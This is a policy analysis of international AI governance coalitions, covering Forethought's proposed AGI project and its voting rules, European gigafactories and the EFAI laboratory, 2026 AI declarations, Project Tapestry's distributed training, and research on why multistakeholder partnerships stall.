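Forethought's 2025 report recommended Intelsat as one model among several, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turned that model into a detailed plan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to build them.

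Votes would follow ownership, divided like this:

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join | 10% | Few would be large enough for a board seat |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, choosing the developer or setting the values the AI should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. No decision could pass if the United States opposed it, since the others could never hold more than 48% of the votes.

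The two-thirds rule protects the other members less than it seems to, because companies may buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of those. The United States would then have two-thirds by itself, restrained only by the need for five other founders to agree. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, even to amend the treaty. This may be an oversight in what the author calls work in progress, but any real negotiators for the smaller countries should check that the condition is included.

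The plan adds physical safeguards because voting rights mean little if one country can seize the machines. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. But the other half of the computing power would be in the United States, and a government determined to take control could try to disable the switches first. These safeguards would make a takeover slower and more visible but probably couldn't prevent one.

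Cost could also put founders off. The plan's forecast is that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The other eight founders' 15% would then be $150 billion, or almost $19 billion each if they split it equally. If the trend that Abecassis and colleagues used continues, a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, and each of the eight would owe about $0.7 billion. Allies can't judge whether 15% is a good deal until they know which forecast is closer.

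The choice of founders also raises objections. The author leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, to improve the chance that China will join later, and admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's people. Five of the nine founders already share intelligence with one another, but the project would need new secrecy agreements with the other four before it could share its weights with them.

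*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes that companies go on developing AGI under government rules, while investors around the world buy shares in them. It presents this as more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. It would be quicker, but shares go to people and countries with money to invest, and a small shareholder has little say over whether a company releases a dangerous model. The 2026 plan also raises the concern that an international project could make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

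### Speed against voice

Intelsat's members signed their interim agreements two years after the American law that started the process, and the network covered the globe five years later. The United States moved this quickly by keeping the group small, leaving the hardest questions for later, and avoiding the UN, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for equal votes. European countries helped by negotiating as a bloc. Developing countries had no part in writing the terms.

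Forethought argues that an international AI project can deliver most of its benefits even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions and the United States makes the rest. This is a good way to avoid bureaucracy, provided those few include the decisions that matter. If they covered the release of model weights but not the choice of data centre sites, the United States could concentrate the computing hardware at home through a series of ordinary votes.

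A middle-power laboratory has no dominant member, so it can share decisions more widely. Its founders could start with CERN's combination of equal votes and a financial majority, which protects both small members and large contributors, and add a few non-government seats that vote only on release and safety. An inspectorate needs to share decisions more widely still, because its rules would apply more widely. The resulting delay would do less harm when it writes rules than when it responds to a suspected breach, so one official should be able to investigate a suspected breach without a vote.

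Interim agreements let founders start quickly, but they give others a say later only if the founders keep their promise to renegotiate. Forethought points out that the American lead in AI might grow, leaving Washington with less reason to give up control than it had in the 1970s. Its draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the member with the most machines might not need the others. Smaller countries would be safer if the interim voting shares changed automatically on a fixed date, well before anyone expected the project to succeed, so that the leading member would need their consent to keep its advantage.

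## Turning signatures into money, computing power and legal duties

Voting rules and cost shares matter only once an organisation exists and has something to spend. Reaching that point takes several signatures, and the later ones are harder to get.

### What each signature commits a backer to

| Step | Who can agree to it | What the signer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A leader or minister alone | Nothing enforceable |
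| Letter of intent or memorandum of understanding | A minister, agency head or chief executive | Usually only to negotiate, study or advise |
| Interim agreement | A government, sometimes with its parliament | A small sum and help with planning, for a fixed time |
| Legal entity | Parliaments, or whichever authority approves the statutes | Whatever the statutes require, such as a share of the budget |
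| Paid contribution | A finance ministry and parliament, or a company's board | Cash, or machines and staff under contract |

A document's title doesn't settle whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to make one. Governments that want to avoid a legal duty therefore write "intend to" instead of the "shall" used in treaties, and often add a sentence stating that the text is not binding.

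Letters of intent generally state plans without creating a duty to pay. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a press release from the German digital ministry, announced the two governments' "intention to establish" a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. That wording gave neither company a right to payment. German and French courts can order a party that breaks off negotiations in bad faith to pay the other side's wasted costs, but not the profits the other side expected from the deal.

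Memorandums of understanding usually commit public bodies to inexpensive help. For example, the European Investment Bank signed one with the European Commission on the EU's planned AI gigafactories. According to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*, the bank agreed to advise companies preparing bids, but its own financing was only "potential".

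Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that had signed a treaty to pool a supercomputer probably couldn't sell the machine while its parliament was still debating ratification. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it takes effect. ITER's members did this, so they could start work during the eleven months between signing their treaty and the organisation legally coming into existence.

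Once a legal entity exists, it can hire staff, open a bank account, sign contracts and go to court. Until then, one of the members has to do these things for the others and carry the risk.

A country can still fail to pay after it has joined. The United States was a full member of ITER when its government asked Congress for $160 million for the project in the 2008 budget. Congress provided about $11 million, and the other members had no practical way to collect the rest.

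Backers can also choose to pay in stages. Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, has a €125 million competition for new European AI laboratories, in which each team can receive up to €27 million in instalments, according to the OECD. This limits the agency's losses if a team does badly. Staged funding would be harder for a shared project, which could not order chips two years ahead with money that depended on next year's review.

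### Where Europe's gigafactories stand

The gigafactories show how long the whole sequence can take. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. Eighteen EU countries have since signed a joint procurement agreement, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, and bidding closed on 12 November 2026, with winners expected early in 2027. Four projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, for a total of up to €5 billion.

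Most of that money is not available yet. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relies on a report by the Reporter portal, puts the amount now available at €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not agreed on. The EU body that runs the tender has firm budget commitments only for the first phase, so a company that plans for both phases risks the second going unfunded.

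France has also committed to buy €100 million of computing capacity for its hospitals, researchers and public offices, Agence Europe reports, but from a gigafactory on French soil. If no French site wins, France seems to have no obligation to buy. Even if one does, the order would cover only about 2% of the average cost of a gigafactory.

The Commission has provided computing time more quickly where the machines already existed. On 19 June 2026 it chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, as the only winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026) reports that the consortium gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. In return it must build an open model with 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The larger European plans do not yet define each side's obligations and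 their duration this clearly.

### Three declarations of 2026

The year's best-known AI declarations all belong in the first row of the table above, but they differ in who signed them and in the pressure behind them.

| Declaration | Who signed | Who stayed out | What signers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | Nothing binding |
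| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta; Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the first signers | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines |
| San Francisco Declaration | Members of the US-led Pax Silica group, which Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined | China | Cooperation on AI supply chains |

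Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. Stanciuc (2026) summarises its three demands in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Under the call, companies should test models before release and give outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

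The signers come from every inhabited continent except South America and include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but their governments have authority over few frontier developers. The demand for mandatory testing falls mainly on American and Chinese companies. The signers could require testing themselves before letting a model into their own markets, as LaForge and Orr proposed for middle powers, but the Call does not oblige them to. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it also does not define the thresholds or create a testing regime. The Call remains open for signature, but more signatures would not add to anyone's duties.

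Britain's absence may be tactical. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and endorsing someone else's text first would have left him less to negotiate.

The Paris Call, by contrast, has signatures from companies that would have to do the testing, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, gives the main criticism in its title. A company that promises outside testing "where appropriate" can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful to organisers, because somebody has to receive the alerts, check them and pass them on. A small office to do this would cost little, and the signers could pay for it without negotiating a treaty. Running it would also give them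 a reason to keep meeting.

Canada signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. France and Japan did not sign the Call for Control, but France leads Europe's joint laboratory and Japan has its own large AI programme. Signing a declaration is therefore a poor predictor of whether a government will spend money.

The San Francisco Declaration concerns chips and supply chains more than safety, and the United States leads the group behind it, Pax Silica. Membership could be more binding in practice than either of the other texts, because Washington decides who can buy the most advanced American chips. The State Department's draft letter of August, which would have told members to avoid "duplicative initiatives", shows how this might work. That condition would have lacked parliamentary approval and could not be enforced in court, but a government waiting for an export licence might comply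 anyway. Organisers of a shared project should therefore ask potential members about the informal expectations they have accepted as well as the treaties they have signed.

### From Berlin to Paris

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the best current test of whether governments can turn a declaration into a working laboratory. It began in autumn 2025 as the "European Frontier AI Initiative". The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) traces it to the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission published that October.

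France and Germany took up the idea of a shared AI laboratory at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit* lists frontier AI among the subjects of their joint roadmap, along with cloud markets, data protection and simpler regulation. Companies at the summit pledged more than €12 billion for digital investment in Europe, but the money was for their own projects. The German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025) reports the €12 billion but does not mention the laboratory.

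Blankertz (2025) wrote in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* that the most tangible result of the Franco-German cooperation was a promotional video for a text-editing tool. She thought most citizens might find that tool more useful than a frontier model, and argued that chasing the frontier would strengthen the big American companies because Europe would be copying their research agenda. She also noted that the summit's organisers gave civil society groups almost no time on stage.

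At that point, the laboratory was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, quoting the founders' aim of creating the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". On 13 January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cited an internal document that gave late March as the launch date.

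The initiative did not launch in March. In April the Commission's AI Office held the first meeting of an expert forum meant to inform it, and in July the office published the conclusions of more than 100 experts. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe. Their first priority was to remove barriers to private investment, starting with shortages of computing power and energy. Some also wanted public money for a few risky bets, including alternatives to current methods.

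On 2 December President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the launch in Paris. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland had joined France, Germany and the Netherlands. The founders expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year later than originally planned.

### Is it the same project?

EFAI almost certainly continues the earlier EU frontier AI lab initiative, though the evidence is indirect. France, Germany and the Commission drove the earlier project and helped to launch the later one. Both plans describe a non-profit laboratory with public and private money, open to more countries. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* named physical AI and world models among the early research priorities, and EFAI intends to work on both. (A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action,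 such as a robot pushing a box.) The initials EFAI fit both names because the founders only replaced "Frontier" with "Future".

The new word reflects a change of aim. The 2025 announcement promised models that would "push the frontiers of AI". The founders now describe research that is too long-term for venture capital, needs too much computing power for universities, and goes "beyond large language models", as the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts it. Some coverage still describes the earlier aim, such as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, which presents EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

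The narrower aim fits the budget better and follows some of the experts' advice about alternative approaches. It also makes the project harder to sell as insurance against a foreign cut-off, because a ministry that loses access to an American language model cannot replace it with an experimental world model.

### What EFAI's backers have promised

| Item | Status at the launch | Still unspecified |
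|---|---|---|
| Private support | Promised: €800 million over five years | Each company's share, the cash portion, the payment dates |
| Public computing time | Under study: 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | Machines, sites, each country's share |
| EU computing time to match | The Commission promises a quick decision | The amount |
| Consortium of states | In preparation | Final members |
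| Laboratory | In preparation | Director, first programmes |
| Results | Open science promised | Licences for findings, models and weights |

The private pledge is the firmest item. Spread evenly, it comes to €160 million a year, about 6% of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2027. The laboratory will have less than that to spend, because part of the support will arrive as computing time and engineering help. If half came as cash, the laboratory would have €80 million a year, enough to employ 200 people at an average cost of €400,000 each and nothing else. AMD may also count its chips at list price rather than at cost.

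It is unclear who owes the €800 million. The Polish report *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, from Super Express, attributes more than €800 million to AMD and the German cloud company Schwarz Digits. The Élysée attributes the €800 million to the founding private partners, "including" those two, so the group may also include companies it hasn't named.

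OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit laboratory, shows why the payment dates matter. When it launched in December 2015, its founders announced $1 billion in commitments, but nobody had signed a contract to pay the money. OpenAI later turned to investors instead. It said in 2024 that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from all its other donors.

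EFAI's governments have promised less than the companies. The Élysée's English text describes the seven countries as "planning" to provide the computing time. Libnanews and Super Express report that the countries are still studying this, and Super Express gives 100 million GPU-hours as the upper limit.

Supplying 100 million GPU-hours in a year would take about 11,400 processors running without a break. Real machines stop for repairs and sit idle between jobs, so at 80% use the states would have to set aside about 14,300. That is more than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, but less than 0.5% of the three million chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours in 2024. A year's allowance would cover dozens of runs of that size, but far fewer if it also had to cover experiments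 and failed attempts.

How useful the hours are depends on the type and location of the processors. A team can train a large model on 11,400 processors in one building, but if each of the seven countries hosted an equal share, each would have only about 1,600. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about three times as many calculations in an hour as its predecessor, the A100, so the same pledge could provide about three times as much computing on the newer chip. Governments that wanted a precise pledge would name the type of chip and the number that must be available together, and would promise to replace the chips during the five years.

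Subtracting the €800 million from the total of "more than €1 billion" leaves a little over €200 million. If that covers all 500 million public GPU-hours, each hour is worth about €0.40, far below a commercial rent of, say, €2. If it covers only the first year's hours, each is worth about €2. The second reading seems more plausible, but it would mean the total combines five years of private support with one year of public support.

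The companies' other promises in Paris show that they prefer to fund projects they would control. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML plan to develop computing capacity together, and BMW, Siemens and Airbus are among the firms planning chip design centres. EFAI's open science, by contrast, will also benefit the companies' competitors.

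### The legal steps that remain

The founders have chosen to split the project between a consortium and a laboratory. The states will form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU countries use to run joint digital projects. A paper from the Council of the EU lists earlier EDICs, including one for language technologies. The consortium will hold the computing time and own shares in the laboratory, which will be a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them.

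This separation lets the laboratory hire and make decisions like a company while governments keep control of their computers. But it carries the same danger ITER ran into with its members' agencies. If a national computing centre gives priority to its own users, EFAI's director will need a contract that forbids this.

Under EU law, an EDIC needs at least three member states and the Commission's approval. Each government must follow its own national procedure before joining. If each of the seven independently has a 90% chance of finishing by spring 2027, the chance that all seven finish is only 48%, but at least three almost certainly will. The minimum of three works as a participation threshold, so one slow parliament cannot stop the consortium from starting. However, a consortium of three would probably start with far fewer than 100 million hours.

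An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, set the first research directions and write the rules for sharing public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. They serve in a personal capacity, so their decisions do not commit their employers.

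The Centre for Future Generations had listed five decisions for the founders to make before launching: a precise mission, a way to share resources, security for sensitive research, a leader with both technical and political skill, and governance that could act quickly. By 2 December the founders had settled the legal structure and narrowed the mission, but they had not found a leader or divided the computing time. Open science is also hard to reconcile with the Centre's wish for security, since researchers cannot publish a result and keep it from foreign intelligence services.

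These gaps could be filled without another summit before the next announcement, which is due when operations begin. The companies could sign contracts that specify amounts, dates and the value of any in-kind support. The seven governments could publish a reservation agreement for named machines. The laboratory could adopt licence terms before its researchers produce anything that might be disputed. EFAI's founders could also sign an interim agreement, as CERN's did, if they wanted to hire a director before the consortium legally exists.

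EFAI would still fall well short of the larger plans for a European laboratory. The Centre's CERN for AI would need about €11 billion a year, whereas EFAI's announced resources come to a few hundred million euros a year, even if its computing time is valued generously. But a small laboratory that opens on time could persuade governments to pay for a larger one.

### Project Tapestry

In Project Tapestry, by contrast, members work together before they pool anything. The AI Alliance, a network of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, runs it. The project aims to let countries and institutions train AI models jointly while each keeps its own data and machines.

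On 1 October 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) announced its first technical results. Teams ran two proofs of concept across four sites in total, without moving the training data. In one proof of concept, BharatGen, an Indian programme that develops open models with government support, trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia. Teams also adapted a language model to understand Indian and Vietnamese culture better. The Alliance calls this work an "initial demonstration".

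The project's members and collaborators come from Vietnam, India, Japan, Bhutan, Australia and the United States, and their commitments vary widely. BharatGen and Monash have supplied computing power and engineers. BharatGen was also to host a workshop in Mumbai on 15 October to plan India's next steps. Vietnam has taken part from early on. Its leader, Tô Lâm, met the organisers in New York in September, but the two sides only "affirmed an intention to collaborate" on a Vietnamese model. Stony Brook University in New York joined recently.

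The Alliance has disclosed no budget for Tapestry, no size for the models and no scores that compare them with models trained in one place. Members seem to contribute mostly by doing the work themselves. That avoids arguments over sites and contribution formulas, and each partner can leave with its data and equipment intact, but it also leaves partners with no duty to stay. If one drops out halfway through a training run, it takes its processors with it, and the others have to find replacements or finish with fewer.

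The main technical difficulty is the speed of the connection between sites. Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each. One full set of changes is 140 gigabytes, which takes almost two minutes to send over a fast link of 10 gigabits a second. If a training step takes five seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, they spend more than 95% of their time waiting. If they exchange changes only after every 500 steps, waiting adds less than 5% to the training time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the merged model may learn less from each step than a model trained at one site.

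Researchers have found ways to limit that loss, and distributed training could suit Tapestry's purpose even if it stays somewhat inefficient. A model for Vietnamese or for India's many languages depends more on local text and local speakers than on the largest possible cluster, and governments may refuse to send that text abroad. Distributed training lets each site keep its data, but the model changes it sends out can still reveal something about that data. A health ministry would need extra safeguards, such as adding random noise to the changes, which usually make the model less accurate.

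Distributed training works less well for a laboratory that aims at the frontier. Four modest sites still have only modest computing power when combined, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Distributed training could still complement a central cluster. The cluster would train a general model, and national sites would adapt it on data that stays in their own countries. Members would first have to agree who owns the merged model and who may keep using it after a partner leaves.

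## Where coalitions stall and how to see it early

Coalitions that fail usually hold a launch, open a website and then produce very little, rather than collapse in public. Their members go on listing them as achievements. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from environmental and development policy, where governments promoted hundreds of partnerships at once and researchers checked on them years later.

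### The Johannesburg partnerships

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments asked companies, charities and public agencies to form partnerships to put the summit's goals into practice. About 340 registered with the UN. After more than five years, a research team in Amsterdam found that about 38% had little or no measurable output, according to *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015). Another 86 were active, but their work had no direct relation to their stated goals. In total, 211 were inactive, had produced nothing or were doing something other than what they had promised.

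These figures fit a sample of 330 better than one of 340. Friends of Governance for Sustainable Development, an informal group at the UN, gives 330 for the same findings. On that count, 119 partnerships, a little over a third, did roughly what they had said they would, 86 did something else, and 125 produced little or nothing.

Few partnerships had the means to do much. Only 15% indicated a budget plan, 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space, and 5% disclosed a memorandum of understanding between the partners. Some may have had budgets or staff they didn't disclose, but a partnership trying to raise money has little reason to hide a budget.

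Pattberg and Widerberg describe the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Forest Stewardship Council as highly effective, though Greenpeace International later left the council. Later partnerships seem to have learned little from these successes. Higham, Bäckstrand and colleagues find in *Multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* that partnerships working towards the UN's 2030 goals repeat many of the earlier shortcomings. Of 473 cross-border partnerships in the UN's newer registry, about 22% showed no sign of activity beyond their entry. That is lower than the earlier 38%, but the newer test was easier to pass because any online activity counted.

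### What the researchers counted as output

The Amsterdam team recorded up to three functions that each partnership claimed on its website and in its publications, such as training people or raising funds, then looked for products that matched them. Global Data Lab's *Climate Cooperative Initiatives Database* explains a later version of the method, which scores each initiative from 0 to 1 by the share of its functions that have at least one relevant output. An initiative that claims to do research, train people and provide funding scores 0.67 if it publishes a study and a training manual but provides no funding. Global Data Lab rates that "medium-high" and considers initiatives that score 0.25 or less to be largely promises on paper.

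The test is lenient. A conference of policymakers counts as a relevant output for spreading knowledge, building institutions and planning policy, so a coalition that claimed only those three functions could earn a full score by holding one a year. Global Data Lab warns that a full score does not show that an initiative solved its problem, but an initiative with no relevant output cannot take credit for any improvement. The Johannesburg failures are therefore more certain than the successes, though a few partnerships counted as failures may have worked without publishing anything.

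The sample covers only partnerships that registered, so it misses those that broke up before registering. It also excludes treaty organisations such as CERN. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the figures whether ordinary government programmes with the same aims would have done better.

*Multi-stakeholder partnerships for implementing the 2030 Agenda* (2016) notes that the term "multi-stakeholder partnership" covers everything from multi-billion-dollar programmes such as the Global Fund to a partnership that promotes handwashing. The Johannesburg record is a fair guide to AI declarations and loose networks, which are easy to join and carry no penalty for doing nothing. It is a poorer guide to a treaty laboratory with a budget, which is more likely to run late and overspend, as ITER did, than to become inactive.

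Pattberg and Widerberg cite research that expects partnerships to do worse on problems with competing interests and no clear solution. Frontier AI has both, so in this respect it is a harder case than a clean water project, where partners usually want the same thing.

### Strong institutions or powerful members?

Organisers often put most of their effort into signing up an important government or a famous company. Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011), in *Explaining variation in the effectiveness of transnational energy partnerships*, tested whether this is the right priority. They examined whether the effectiveness of the 46 energy partnerships in the Johannesburg database was better explained by organisational structures and procedures or by having important companies and powerful northern states as members. They also studied ten partnerships closely, five that seemed the most effective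 and five that were running with modest results.

They concluded that how far a partnership had become a formal organisation explained the most about its results, and that powerful members might improve those results further. Other studies that Pattberg and Widerberg cite agree that full-time staff help, and that a formal organisation does better than a loose network whose secretariat is part of another body.

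The ten close cases behind this finding were all operating, so they cannot show why other partnerships failed. Institutions may also be a result of success as well as a cause, since a partnership that attracts money can afford to hire people. The finding still suggests that organisers of an AI project should hire a director before they seek another signatory. EFAI launched with seven governments and no director. The finding applies less well to an inspectorate, which cannot do without the United States and China.

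### How a difficulty becomes a barrier

*Make it or break it* (Wanner-Freyland and Miljand, 2026) surveyed and interviewed people in 15 partnerships about what had held the partnerships back. It drew on 28 interviews and 49 survey responses, most of them from four large programmes against deforestation. Respondents rated nearly everything that is supposed to help a partnership as helpful, from trust to clear targets, so those ratings did little to distinguish success from failure. Respondents disagreed much more about what got in the way.

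The two researchers distinguish challenges, which a partnership can work around, from critical barriers, which can stop it even when everything else is favourable. Removing a barrier doesn't guarantee success. For example, a partnership that a hostile government could block can still be ineffective under a friendly one. They identify three critical barriers: too few resources, shifting government priorities and partners who stop making an effort.

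The interviews show how ordinary difficulties can stall a partnership. Most partnerships depend on short grants, so their staff spend time applying for the next grant instead of doing the work that would justify it. Elections bring new ministers, and officials who have learned how the partnership works move to other jobs. One interviewee described a champion in a state-owned company whom the company moved after about eight months. Another compared the early days to an arranged marriage between partners who normally competed and did not trust one another, a description that would fit a joint project between AI developers quite well.

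One interviewee called political will the main barrier, and thought that a partnership could manage with too little money if the political environment was favourable. Organisers can prepare for a change of government, as the World Bank-led Amazon Sustainable Landscapes Programme does. It keeps a short introduction in three languages for new officials, and has a champion in each country who can introduce the programme to them. The champion is often a technical specialist who is likely to keep the job when ministers change.

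EFAI's founders may need something similar soon. France elects a new president in spring 2027, as the laboratory is due to open, and Macron, the initiative's most prominent champion, cannot run again.

Governments, funders and companies replied to the survey less often than charities and international organisations, so the complaints about governments come mostly from outside government. Respondents also had trouble understanding "institutionalisation", and the researchers dropped it from their analysis. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict what Szulecki and colleagues found.

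### A label that everyone can support

Ursula von der Leyen first promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. At least 14 proposals and three existing projects have used the label for different things. Science|Business' *Commission to adopt AI in science strategy on October 7* reports that the Commission based its RAISE scheme on the idea, but planned to link existing sites across Europe rather than build a new one. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) puts the pilot's budget at €107 million, about 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues estimated for a "CERN for AI" laboratory.

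Hoos and Irgens deny that the European Commission's AI schemes deserve the CERN name, and accuse it of playing with words. They list independence from industry, one physical site and a flow of scientists back to their home countries among the features that made CERN work. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the Centre for Future Generations, quotes the centre's AI director, Max Reddel, as saying that the Commission's strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". He thought Europe should choose between giving academics computing time, setting up an agency to fund risky innovation, and building a frontier laboratory with its own staff.

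The Commission had reasons to avoid that choice. A Commission source told Science|Business that member states would find it hard to agree on one location for something as sensitive as AI. Officials also said the scientists they consulted preferred to strengthen what Europe already had. Hoos and Irgens lead a network that wants a central laboratory, so they aren't neutral either. But under that label, everybody could support the plan without settling what it was. Hoos had warned that a distributed institute could turn into "relatively cost-neutral rebranding" of existing programmes.

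Organisers can spot a likely stall early by asking each founder separately what the project will have built in a year and what it will refuse to do. If the answers differ, the founders have not agreed on what the project is. Another warning sign is a plan whose components mostly existed before the announcement.

The remedy is a goal specific enough that everyone could see if the project missed it. Pattberg and Widerberg argue that precise goals reassure governments and companies that are deciding whether to invest, while vague ones make it impossible to check compliance. *Partnerships for sustainability in contemporary global governance* (2022) reports that partnerships with fairly concrete, limited targets put strong emphasis on reaching them. A precise goal will drive away some governments that liked being associated with the project, but losing them costs less before the project has ordered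 its chips.

### A necessary government refuses

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

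No redrafting on the last night could have satisfied both Britain and the United States. Stronger language on security might have brought Britain in, but it would not have won over an American government that disliked the idea of governing AI internationally, and it might have lost other signatures.

The American refusal was foreseeable. The Biden administration had signed the declaration at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris meeting, revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day and soon gave his officials 180 days to write a new plan. American diplomats in Paris had no settled policy to negotiate from. When a government has no settled policy, organisers would do better to postpone its decision than to force it.

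A government that means to refuse often asks to remove whole subjects from a draft instead of proposing different wording. It may also send officials too junior to agree to anything.

The damage from a government staying out depends on what the coalition is for. The Paris statement was not binding, so it lost little except prestige, but an inspectorate could not work without the United States. Organisers can limit the risk by sorting governments, before drafting anything, into those the project needs from the start, those it will need later and those that would be welcome but not essential. They can then write the draft with the first group and publish the terms on which the second group could join, so that those governments cannot reopen the whole negotiation when they do.

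### Pledges that nobody collects

Governments tend to deliver less money than they announce. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €200 billion of investment in AI, with €20 billion of it from the EU. Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025) noted that she gave few details. The 2026 gigafactory tender offered at most a quarter of the EU share. The comparison isn't exact, because the €20 billion may also have covered other spending, but a company that planned its investment around the announced figure would have made a serious mistake.

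Such pledges may be honest, but the person who makes the promise rarely controls the payment, and a headline total can combine new money, old money, loans and investments that companies would have made anyway.

A project can run short of money even when its funding total, discounted for risk, looks sufficient. Suppose a laboratory needs €300 million for its first year. Backers have signed contracts for €200 million. A parliament has yet to vote on another €200 million, and the organisers put the chance of approval at 60%. A cloud company has offered computing time with a list price of €100 million, which the laboratory values at half that. The expected total is €370 million, €70 million more than the laboratory needs. But the parliament will pay either the full amount or nothing, so there is a 40% chance that the laboratory has only €250 million and cannot open.

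Backers can check that each payment has a date and a matching line in the next national budget. A government that is late with a small first instalment will probably be late with the large ones. Organisers can ask for a token payment when members sign, publish a register showing which pledges have legal approval, and give votes only to members who have paid. An AI laboratory could reasonably suspend a member's vote after three months of arrears, compared with two years at CERN.

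### One objection is enough

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate arms treaties, works by consensus. In August 1996, after more than two years of talks on a ban on nuclear tests, India blocked the final text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly approved it that September by 158 votes to three. The Conference has not completed a treaty since.

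The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by vote in 1996, after India had blocked consensus in the negotiations. But the treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it, so any one of them can still block it. By 2025 several, including the United States, China and India, had not ratified. Founders of an AI body who move from consensus to voting should check that their ratification rule doesn't also give individual countries a veto.

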